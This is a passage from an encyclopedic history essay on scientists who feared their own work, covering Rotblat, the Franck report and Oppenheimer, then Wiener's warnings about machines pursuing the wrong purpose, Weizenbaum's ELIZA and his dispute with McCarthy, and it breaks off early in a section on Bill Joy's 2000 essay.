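# AI researchers' ambivalence about their own work, from Norbert Wiener to Bill Joy, Hugo de Garis and Geoffrey Hinton

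## What it means to fear the results of one's own research

Since the late 1940s, some of the people who built computing and artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that their work, or the work it makes possible, may harm humanity or even end it. Most of them kept working afterward. When he wrote *The Artilect War* (2001), the Sydney-born computer scientist Hugo de Garis headed a group at Utah State University that designed what he called artificial brains. On the first page of the manuscript, he imagined a reader asking him, "why don't you just stop it and do something else?" He replied that the prospect of building something godlike filled him with religious awe, and he carried on. Later in the same chapter, he described himself as torn and "ambivalent".

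Ambivalence here means being drawn to one's own work and fearing its results at the same time. A scientist who regrets a piece of work, by contrast, has usually finished it and wishes it had gone otherwise. Opponents reject the work, and most outside critics of a technology belong in this group. A philosopher who thinks nobody should build thinking machines, for example, has no laboratory to give up. People move between these states, and a single interview often leaves it unclear where someone stands.

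Ambivalent researchers get a hearing partly because they know the work firsthand and partly because warning about it may lose them funding or the goodwill of colleagues. These are reasons to take them seriously, but not conclusive ones, because a warning may also benefit the researcher. Saying that one's research might end the world implies that it is tremendously important, which may help attract readers or grants.

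Discussing these fears requires some vocabulary. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that never ended would count, but not a terrible war from which people recovered. "p(doom)" is an informal, half-joking term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. These estimates rest on personal judgement, and two people who give the same number may disagree about what counts as doom and by what date, so it's unwise to read much into small differences.

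### Five courses and four questions

A researcher who has come to fear the results of the work can, broadly, do one of five things:

- carry on, and leave the worrying to others;
- carry on and warn, as de Garis did;
- change the subject of research, and so stay a scientist while dropping the dangerous part;
- leave the project or the employer;
- campaign for limits, whether by law, by treaty or by agreement within the profession.

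A person can take several of these courses, in sequence or at once. It helps to compare people by what they feared, how close their own work was to it, what they did, and what followed for their career and for public debate.

A researcher's warning looks different depending on how close the danger is to their own work. The profile *Hugo de Garis* compares de Garis with two technologists who had recently taken warnings to the media, Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. They warned about AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering while working on distributed computing for the internet and on computer vision, which the profile describes as only indirectly related. De Garis warned about the brain building he did himself, which made him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions", according to the profile. The contrast seems fair, but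 it understates how close Joy and Lanier were to what they warned about, since computer vision is a branch of AI by most definitions.

### The atomic scientists

People in computing who look for a precedent usually turn to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Joy drew on their example in a 2000 essay. Between them, the physicists took all five courses, and several left careful accounts of their reasons.

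According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat did early research on the bomb in England with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, before both men joined the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Rotblat feared the kind of weapon he was helping to build, but he took part because he believed that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using a German one.

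That reason began to weaken in March 1944. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked over dinner at the Chadwicks' that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt the remark as the betrayal of an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr told him that he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and Rotblat asked for permission to go home.

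The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick dossier. Its compilers alleged that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. They had also invented conversations and given them dates, which made the story easy to refute, and the chief conceded that the dossier was worthless. But Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe on a private matter, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules, and this left him vulnerable. The chief insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

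*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat then spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of nuclear physics, because he wanted to decide for himself what his research would be used for.

Rotblat was puzzled that others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. He learned their reasons in conversations before he left and long afterwards. The most common was curiosity. People wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and they meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Some expected a quick end to the war with Japan to save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups were the minority with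 a social conscience, and that most of the scientists were content to let someone else decide. All of them took the first course, carrying on with the work.

The choice may have looked less clear in 1944 than it did to Rotblat forty years later. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the team that first isolated plutonium, recalled in an interview for IEER's *Always the Target* that he and his colleagues had expected Germany to be the target until it surrendered. But that expectation doesn't explain why the work continued after the surrender on 8 May 1945, more than two months before the first test.

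The fear of a German bomb was an early form of the replacement argument, the claim that abstaining changes nothing because someone else would do the same work. In 1944 that someone else was the German government, and it was possible to find out whether it was really building a bomb. Rotblat treated the German threat as a reason to work only for as long as it lasted. For many of his colleagues it seems to have been a reason to start, and by the time it was gone they had other reasons to continue.

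#### The Franck report

Scientists had second thoughts earlier in Chicago, where the project's Metallurgical Laboratory had largely finished its main task of proving that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and working out how to produce plutonium. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the Chicago scientists had more time and distance for doubts than those at Los Alamos. There were doubts at Los Alamos too, but the physicist Robert Wilson, who headed its research division, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview* that the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was unwilling to discuss the morality of the bomb with him.

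On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck completed a secret report for the government, *The Franck Report*. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) felt a duty to speak because they were "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind knew nothing. They discussed what would happen once the world learned of the bomb, but did not propose to stop the research.

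The Franck Report argued that secrecy would not protect the United States for long, because physicists elsewhere knew the basic facts and Soviet scientists could retrace the work within a few years. The United States could not corner the world's uranium either, and a larger stockpile would not help much because striking first gave such a large advantage. That left international control, which depended on trust, and a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy much of that trust. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If the United Nations and the American public then approved, the United States might still use the bomb on Japan, perhaps after an ultimatum.

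The committee also thought that if international control was hopeless, even a demonstration might be a mistake. They expected the arms race to start no later than the morning after a demonstration, and thought America would do better to delay the start and lengthen its lead. They therefore had reason to oppose an early, unannounced attack whether or not international control was possible, and their reasoning in the second case did not depend on humanitarian concerns.

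The Franck Report's forecast was fairly accurate. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years later. But the report's advice was not followed. The committee that advised President Truman on the bomb took up the question again on 21 June 1945 and still saw no alternative to using it. According to CERN Courier, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, recommended immediate military use. A military censor later inked out one whole sentence of the report, directly after the passage in which Franck and his colleagues explain that they had built the weapon so fast because they feared Germany.

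The seven had continued their research and warned about it, but they sent their warning in secret to a government office, and the public could read none of it until the war was over.

#### Oppenheimer on sweetness and sin

In *Farewell, Los Alamos*, a speech given on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as director, Oppenheimer (1945) explained why people had stayed. He began with the fear that the enemy would get the weapon first, which he granted "wore off a little" as victory became certain. Other reasons were curiosity and a sense of adventure. Some had felt that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it. Another reason was the feeling that the United States was less likely than any other country to let the weapon lead to disaster, an argument that founders of AI companies would make about themselves some seventy years later. Oppenheimer said that he believed all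 of these reasons and had probably used them all, but he then set them aside and called the work "an organic necessity": "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

This description agrees with what Rotblat heard about curiosity, but it doesn't hold up as a justification, because Rotblat was a scientist and he stopped.

Oppenheimer used the phrase "technically sweet" about the hydrogen bomb in 1954, when he testified at the hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance. In late 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the bomb, but by early 1951 a promising design had appeared. He testified that if the committee had known of this design in 1949, he could not imagine its report having the same tone, since "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". The argument about what to do with it comes afterwards,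 he added, as it had with the atomic bomb. His testimony is an unusually plain account of how the first course, carrying on, feels from inside. He had put serious objections on record, and he was explaining that a better design would have softened them. This is more specific, and arguably worse, than the general confession on behalf of science that people often take the line to be.

Oppenheimer's other famous remark comes from a 1947 lecture, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), in which he said that "the physicists have known sin" and that this was "a knowledge which they cannot lose". Time reported it as a frank admission of guilt, but the surrounding passage is more guarded. Oppenheimer thought that radar had done more than the bomb to decide the war, yet he doubted that work on radar alone would have troubled physicists so deeply. He attributed the difference to how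 closely they were involved with the bomb. Its physics "came straight out of our laboratories and our journals", and physicists had suggested the weapon, supported it and in large measure built it. In the same lecture he was cheerful about the state of physics, which was booming. The remark looks back, so it is nearer to regret than to ambivalence, but it is an odd regret, because he did not go on to say that the physicists should have refused. He continued to advise the government on atomic weapons.

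#### From Los Alamos to Pugwash

After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of the scientists campaigned for limits. Wilson, who had stayed at Los Alamos, helped organise the Association of Los Alamos Scientists, which called for international control of atomic energy (*Robert R. Wilson*, Voices of the Manhattan Project). Several such groups merged into the Federation of American Scientists. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck report, became editor of the new *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945.

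In Britain, Rotblat helped set up the Atomic Scientists Association and organised its Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and evil sides of nuclear energy. This work led him to collaborate with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, and their collaboration led to the Pugwash Conferences, first held in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. There, scientists from both sides of the Cold War, including old colleagues of Rotblat's from the Manhattan Project, discussed nuclear weapons in private. Rotblat and the Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

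Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, for which people tend to remember him, could hardly have had much effect at the time because he was under orders not to explain it. Any influence he had on public debate came from decades of campaigning, although his having left surely gave it more weight. Nor did he claim to have settled the matter for himself. Forty years later, he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

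Unlike AI, the bomb was a secret state project with a single purpose. Taxpayers funded it, one government would decide on its use, and a scientist who had joined to forestall Hitler could tell roughly when that purpose had gone. AI is largely commercial and has many purposes. De Garis expected people to buy cleaning robots, teaching machines and robot babysitters, and to replace them every few years with cleverer models. He expected armies to buy them too, and found it difficult to imagine what could stop this short of a mass political movement. A worried AI researcher has no single purpose that could end as the bomb's did, and can nearly always point to some use of the work that is plainly good. In 2001, for example, de Garis wrote that it was too early to stop because robots would first spend decades taking over boring, dirty and dangerous jobs.

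## Norbert Wiener and Joseph Weizenbaum: two early critics from inside computing

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent much of the Second World War working on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Ideas from that work helped found the science of automatic control, and within two years of the war's end he was warning the public about his own field. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist a generation younger, became a critic after he saw how people behaved toward a program he had written in the 1960s. Both men kept their chairs at MIT and annoyed colleagues, but they feared different things.

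### From aiming guns to cybernetics

A shell took many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so a gunner had to aim where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow treated this as a statistical problem. They took the aircraft's track as a series of imprecise measurements and forecast its position a few seconds ahead with a weighted sum of the earlier ones. If f(t) is the measured position at time t, the forecast is ∫ w(s) f(t − s) ds, taken over all past intervals s. The hard part was finding the weights w that minimize the forecast's average squared error. Wiener showed how to calculate them from how strongly measurements taken some seconds apart were correlated.

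The method works only if pilots are somewhat predictable. Wiener came to think that they were, because they steered by feedback. A pilot under fire compares his actual course with the one he wants and acts to reduce the difference, and a gunner does the same with his aim. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) recounts that Wiener first saw the predictor as a model of the enemy pilot's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and then of the many feedback systems in the human body. After the war he called the resulting science cybernetics, which also included learning and intention. The predictor never went into service.

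In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, in a passage reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), Wiener pointed out that a fast computer could act as the central nervous system of an automatic factory, with photoelectric cells for eyes and motors for muscles. He wrote that he and his colleagues had helped to start a science with great possibilities for good and evil, and could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He did not think they could suppress it, since that would leave the field to the least responsible engineers. But they could explain the trend to the public and keep their own work to subjects such as physiology, far from war and exploitation. He had only a very slight hope that the good would outweigh the harm.

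### A missile paper and a letter to the unions

Wiener had already applied this rule once. In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947), his reply to a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company who had asked for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener wrote that scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving it was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the experience of the atomic scientists showed that a researcher on such a project ends up handing unlimited power to the people he trusts least. He also believed that guided missiles had no practical use except to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately.

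Wiener didn't claim that his refusal to send the paper would achieve much. The government owned it, and he told his correspondent to request it from them. He wrote that he could protest only "pro forma" but was glad of the chance to raise the issue. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

In *Pure Science*, an article for the Trotskyist weekly *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable at a time when most scientists seemed content with public esteem and unexpected pay rises. He also thought it was of limited use, and that some of Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but more consistent logic. The refusal was probably even less useful than Fenwick supposed, because in 1949 Wiener published his wartime theory of prediction as a book that any missile engineer could buy. Wiener was also wrong about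 what guided missiles were for. By the mid-1950s the US Army was deploying them against bombers, the job for which he had designed his predictor. His letter mattered as a public example, because he put his warning in a magazine and told other scientists to make up their own minds, whereas the Franck committee had warned in secret.

In 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the United Automobile Workers. A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making servo-mechanisms (automatic control devices), and he had turned it down. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949) contains the technical advice he withheld from the company. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers and drive the machinery, while further sensors reported back what the machinery had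 done. This would lead to a car assembly line without workers. Wiener guessed that an unemployment crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made it urgent to replace mobilised workers.

Wiener faced the replacement argument again. He told Reuther that the method was so obvious that other people would soon urge it on industry, and that if he stayed aloof it would go to people less friendly to labour. He offered to support the union without pay, whether it chose to help make the machines and secure the profits for workers or to try to suppress the ideas altogether. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would probably look for a company with a decent labour policy, though he admitted he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough. Rotblat had allowed that the situation with the German bomb project might change, and he left when it did. Wiener assumed that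 someone else would always be ready to do the work, so refusing seemed pointless by itself, and he looked for a better owner for the method.

According to the online essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, Wiener's dealings with the unions left him frustrated and never led to the joint planning he thought necessary. The essay describes his forecast as partly right. In the first wave of automation, from the 1960s, more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, the United Auto Workers. But over the long run, automation doesn't seem to have raised overall unemployment nearly as much as Wiener feared.

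### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener's fears went beyond economics. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age. According to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he compared the new machines to genies, which do what people ask for rather than what they should have asked for. The editor wanted to combine his two drafts, but Wiener declined, and the newspaper published neither. Ten years later he developed the comparison into an argument, first in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science and then in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May.

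Wiener used a checkers program to argue against what he thought was a common belief, that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it. People inferred from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also keeps a record of past games, and from time to time it stops to work out which weights would have best fitted the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer and surprise him with both its tactics and its weights.

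Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine. But he argued that a machine that works much faster than human thought can finish its task before people understand what it is doing, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

An off switch is therefore not enough, because a person must know that something is going wrong in time to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient can no longer sense the body's position and so cannot stand up. He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. If the boy had had to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned first. In another example, someone programs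 a bottle factory for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

These machines all do what someone has told them to do, and Wiener thought this literalness was the point of the old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

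The argument therefore applies only when a machine has the wrong purpose and also acts too fast for anyone to correct it. Wiener's military example illustrates this better than the bottle factory, whose owner has six months to check the warehouse. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing national survival.

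Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He argued that masters want slaves to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that many Greek philosophers must have ended up controlling the Romans who owned them. He thought machines would likewise come closer to dominating people as they became more capable. This argument is weaker than his argument about purposes, because the Greeks had wishes of their own and Wiener did not show that machines would. The argument about purposes doesn't require machines to have wishes, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other worried researchers took it up in the 2020s.

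Wiener did not ask anyone to stop. In the last part of the article he applied the same reasoning to science, which moves so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of where it is going. He argued that scientists could not assume that faster was better, and that they had to use their full imagination to work out where their new powers might lead.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had lost to his own checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the best-known part of his refutation, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that machines resemble genies, since they use no magic and have no will of their own. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing comes out that someone has not put in. If a machine seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's own, specified in advance,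 or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer has written. Anyone who disagreed, Samuel wrote, had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel knew the program far better than Wiener did, and his argument about originality has some merit. The program found its weights by a procedure that he had designed, so in one sense everything in it came from him. But Wiener worried about whether the programmer can foresee the result, and Samuel could not foresee the moves that beat him.

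Samuel's reply misses Wiener's argument about purposes. A factory that buries its owner in bottles is carrying out intentions that someone specified in advance, which is what Wiener was complaining about. Subsidiary intentions make the problem worse, if anything, because they let a machine work toward things that nobody wrote down. The machine's lack of a will doesn't help either, since the broom can drown the apprentice without wanting to. Wiener might not have been much troubled by Samuel's final choice between magic and an illusory will, because he had spent years treating human purpose as a kind of feedback.

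Samuel was no less critical of Wiener two decades later. In comments written for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) praised an older paper by Wiener as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see how largely unjustified his fears were. Computers had done a great deal of good by 1981 and had caused no catastrophe, but Wiener had warned about machines too fast and too capable for people to interrupt, and hardly anyone had yet put such a machine in charge of anything important. In another draft of the comments, Samuel admitted that recent advances in chips would have made Wiener's obsession much worse.

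The press had been kinder to Wiener. *Pessimists Archive* recounts that newspapers presented him as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who predicted that machines would come to rule over people. In an interview shortly before his death in 1964, which U.S. News & World Report printed as *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that machines might someday get the upper hand. He said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness," with some people so bamboozled by the word "machine" that they no longer knew what to leave to machines and what to keep for themselves. Weizenbaum had a similar worry.

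### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum was born in Berlin in 1923 and emigrated to the United States with his Jewish family in 1936. ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, credits him with designing the first computerised banking system before he came to MIT in the 1960s. There he wrote ELIZA, a program that held conversations in typed English, and described it in a 1966 paper. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who draws patients out by reflecting their own words back to them. The role was a clever choice because such a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant, so the program needed no knowledge of the world.

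Suppose that a user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", a line from the conversation that Weizenbaum published. ELIZA turned it into a reply as follows:

1. It read the words from left to right, looking for keywords listed in the script. If it reached a comma or full stop without finding one, it threw away everything up to that point. "Well" is not a keyword, so it dropped "Well".
2. On the way it swapped pronouns, changing "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". "My" is also a keyword, and since each keyword has a rank, ELIZA used the highest-ranking one it had found. Here that was "my".
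3. It tried the patterns listed under that keyword. The first requires a family word such as "mother", and this sentence has none. The second accepts any words, then "your", then any words, and it cuts off "boyfriend made you come here" as the last part.
4. It took the next reply template listed for that pattern. In this case the template was "your" followed by the last part, so ELIZA printed "Your boyfriend made you come here".

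ELIZA also saved a second reply made from the same words. Much later in the conversation, the user typed only "Bullies". When an input contained no keyword, as here, the program printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or used a saved reply. This time it used the saved reply, asking whether that had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there. A reader can hardly help thinking that the therapist has remembered something and seen a connection.

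*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists the three reactions to ELIZA that shocked him: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and some people believed it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand ordinary language. The last was a mistake he could correct by explaining the program, but the first was harder to deal with. Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges.

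Understanding chatbots still doesn't seem to protect people much from responding to them emotionally. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* describes how OpenAI's head of safety, who presumably knew as much about ChatGPT as almost anyone, posted about a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it in 2023, a few days after the company gave it a voice.

The psychiatrists disturbed Weizenbaum most. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had written a similar program, and two colleagues suggested that a computer system might one day treat several hundred patients an hour, relieving the shortage of therapists. Weizenbaum wondered how a psychiatrist could see his own work with patients if he believed that a few rules for rearranging their sentences had captured any part of that work.

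### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum gave his answer in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), he quoted his own statement that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he thought intelligence grows out of experience. People acquire theirs by growing up among other people, and a computer would have to acquire its own in some other way, so its intelligence would remain alien to a certain range of human affairs, however clever it became.

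The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. According to the summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is calculation, which someone can ultimately program, whereas choosing comes from judgement and can take in non-mathematical things such as emotions. Weizenbaum thought that the capacity to choose made people human. A court could, for example, have a computer calculate a sentence from the offence and the offender's record. On Weizenbaum's view, the machine would have decided the sentence but nobody would have chosen it, and the court would have given up its proper job even if its sentences became more consistent.

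Weizenbaum argued that a computer's ability to do a task well did not settle whether it *ought* to do it. He called some projects obscene, including connecting an animal's brain to a computer and replacing people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love, such as psychotherapy. He thought others were wrong because of their likely consequences. His example was speech recognition, which the Defense Department was funding. He wrote that the department saw it as a step toward an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping.

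Weizenbaum also thought that the habit of calculating had already damaged people's ability to choose. Another slide, the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, highlights his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative. They looked for a better method even though their real objection was to what the government was doing.

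The distinction is clear enough for judges and therapists, but much of life lies in between. A bank manager who grants a loan and a doctor who decides which patient to see first both calculate and judge, and Weizenbaum gave no test for telling when calculation has replaced judgment. He relied on readers to share his revulsion at the clear cases and offered little guidance to those who did not.

### McCarthy's review

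John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was both one of those readers and one of the book's targets. In a passage reproduced in The Worm Book's *More Weizenbaum*, Weizenbaum quoted him as saying that the only reason people had not formalised every aspect of the real world was that they lacked a powerful enough logical calculus, and that he was working on it. Alongside this, Weizenbaum recalled standing with his wife over their sleeping children, the two of them speaking to each other in silence.

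In a short early draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made him hard to pin down. He thought Weizenbaum's dislike of analysing living things into parts would, taken literally, rule out medicine and experimental biology. The finished review, "An Unreasonable Book", began by calling the book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum replied to an intermediate draft, in which McCarthy said that the book owed much of its politics to the new left and warned outsiders that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind it.

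Weizenbaum called the warning "bizarre and absurd" and compared the political label to the old habit of calling opponents "commies". He also denied holding several views that McCarthy attributed to him. He had never said that computers could not reason as powerfully as people, and he did not think that science was wrong. He thought that science, like any other system of thought, gives an impoverished picture of life when people treat it as the only legitimate one. He answered the claim that science is the main source of knowledge by asking McCarthy how he knew that his children were his.

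The two men did disagree about psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He wrote that surgeons have to see patients as objects to cut them, but that patients must never be led to see themselves that way. He feared that treatment by a computer would lead them to do so.

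McCarthy replied within days. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976) he conceded some points. He offered to drop the sentence about the new left unless he could make it clearer, and he thought he should reword the comment about academic politics. He also admitted that he had misstated his point about science, and he was not happy with the new version either. He did not concede the argument about alien intelligence. He pointed out that people who are deaf, mute and blind experience the world very differently from other people, yet can develop a surprisingly similar outlook. This is a good objection to the view that understanding people requires the usual senses, but it is weaker against Weizenbaum, because such people have still had human bodies and human parents, and a computer has neither.

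McCarthy preferred to say that lobotomy doesn't cure anyone if it destroys an essential part of the personality. He asked whether it was immoral even to try to build a computer psychiatrist if it underwent medicine's usual tests for efficacy and side effects. Those tests would be a fair way to find out whether a program harms its patients, but Weizenbaum was worried about how the practice would change everyone's idea of a human being, which a clinical trial would not measure. The disagreement had little practical importance in 1976, since McCarthy himself thought that work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and that no existing program deserved support.

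McCarthy's best question was what "obscene" meant, and how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He put it jokingly, but he believed that outsiders were trying to gain power to approve or forbid research, and that a vague charge of immorality from a respected professor would help them. A researcher who objects to some work on moral grounds should give colleagues some idea of which work is unacceptable, and Weizenbaum never defined this very exactly.

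Other colleagues were milder. Buchanan (1976), at Stanford, wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that even readers who were not alarmed could benefit from the challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. Ben (1976), at MIT's own AI laboratory, thanked McCarthy for his review in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, but then listed the good points Weizenbaum had made, "often poorly". Sarasin (2022), rereading the book in German more than forty years later, still found it sweeping, contradictory and even backward-looking.

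Stanford then planned to issue three reviews together, by McCarthy, Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) noted that Lederberg had revised his review, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments, but that McCarthy seemed disinclined to modify his. Weizenbaum added that he "would say 'correct'" instead. Ten years later McCarthy and Weizenbaum were still arguing by email. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986), McCarthy wrote that he had already commented on Weizenbaum's views "at more than sufficient length".

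### What they gave up

Wiener gave up weapons research and at least one industrial client. He kept his professorship, remained free to publish in his field, and went on developing the theory of the learning machines he warned about. He was ambivalent in the sense used here, and he knew it. He found the science absorbing but had very little hope for what the world would do with it. He lost only fees and some goodwill by refusing work, and he was already famous when he issued his warnings, which made him more so.

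Weizenbaum gave up much of his standing among AI researchers. According to Wikipedia's article on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the book separated him from the rest of the field, and he later said he had come to take pride in this. He kept teaching computer science at MIT. By 1985, when ben-Aaron interviewed him for the student newspaper, he was about as well known for his activism as for his teaching. He came closer to opposition than Wiener did, but he opposed only some uses of computers. He did not reject the machines themselves or say that he should never have written ELIZA.

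Their fears also called for different remedies. Wiener feared that a machine would pursue the wrong purpose and that people would find out too late to stop it. Better-chosen purposes or slower machines would have largely reassured him, but not Weizenbaum, who feared what people would voluntarily hand over to machines. A computer therapist that did exactly what its owners and patients wanted, and that anyone could switch off at any time, would not have raised Wiener's concern, but Weizenbaum thought nobody should build such a machine.

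## Bill Joy's essay of 2000 and its argument

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine usually enthusiastic about new technology, printed a long essay by Bill Joy, one of the best-known engineers in Silicon Valley. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included AI, might cause human extinction. Wiener had kept his own work away from weapons, and Weizenbaum had objected to certain uses of computers. Joy went further and proposed that humanity stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

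Joy had built his career on computers, though he wasn't an AI researcher. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote the text editor vi and software that grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. So many people wanted this software that he never finished his doctorate. In 1982 he co-founded Sun Microsystems, which made powerful desktop computers, and became its chief scientist. He helped design three families of microprocessors and worked on the ideas that became the programming language Java. Karin (2000), the director of a national supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had also co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee.

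### Kurzweil, Searle and the Unabomber

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998. He was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness, in a hotel bar after a technology conference. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, joined them and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil said that technical progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

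Joy had always regarded such talk as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record of imagining things and then building them. Searle's objection is little reassurance even if it is correct, because a robot that feels nothing can still take people's jobs and use up their land.

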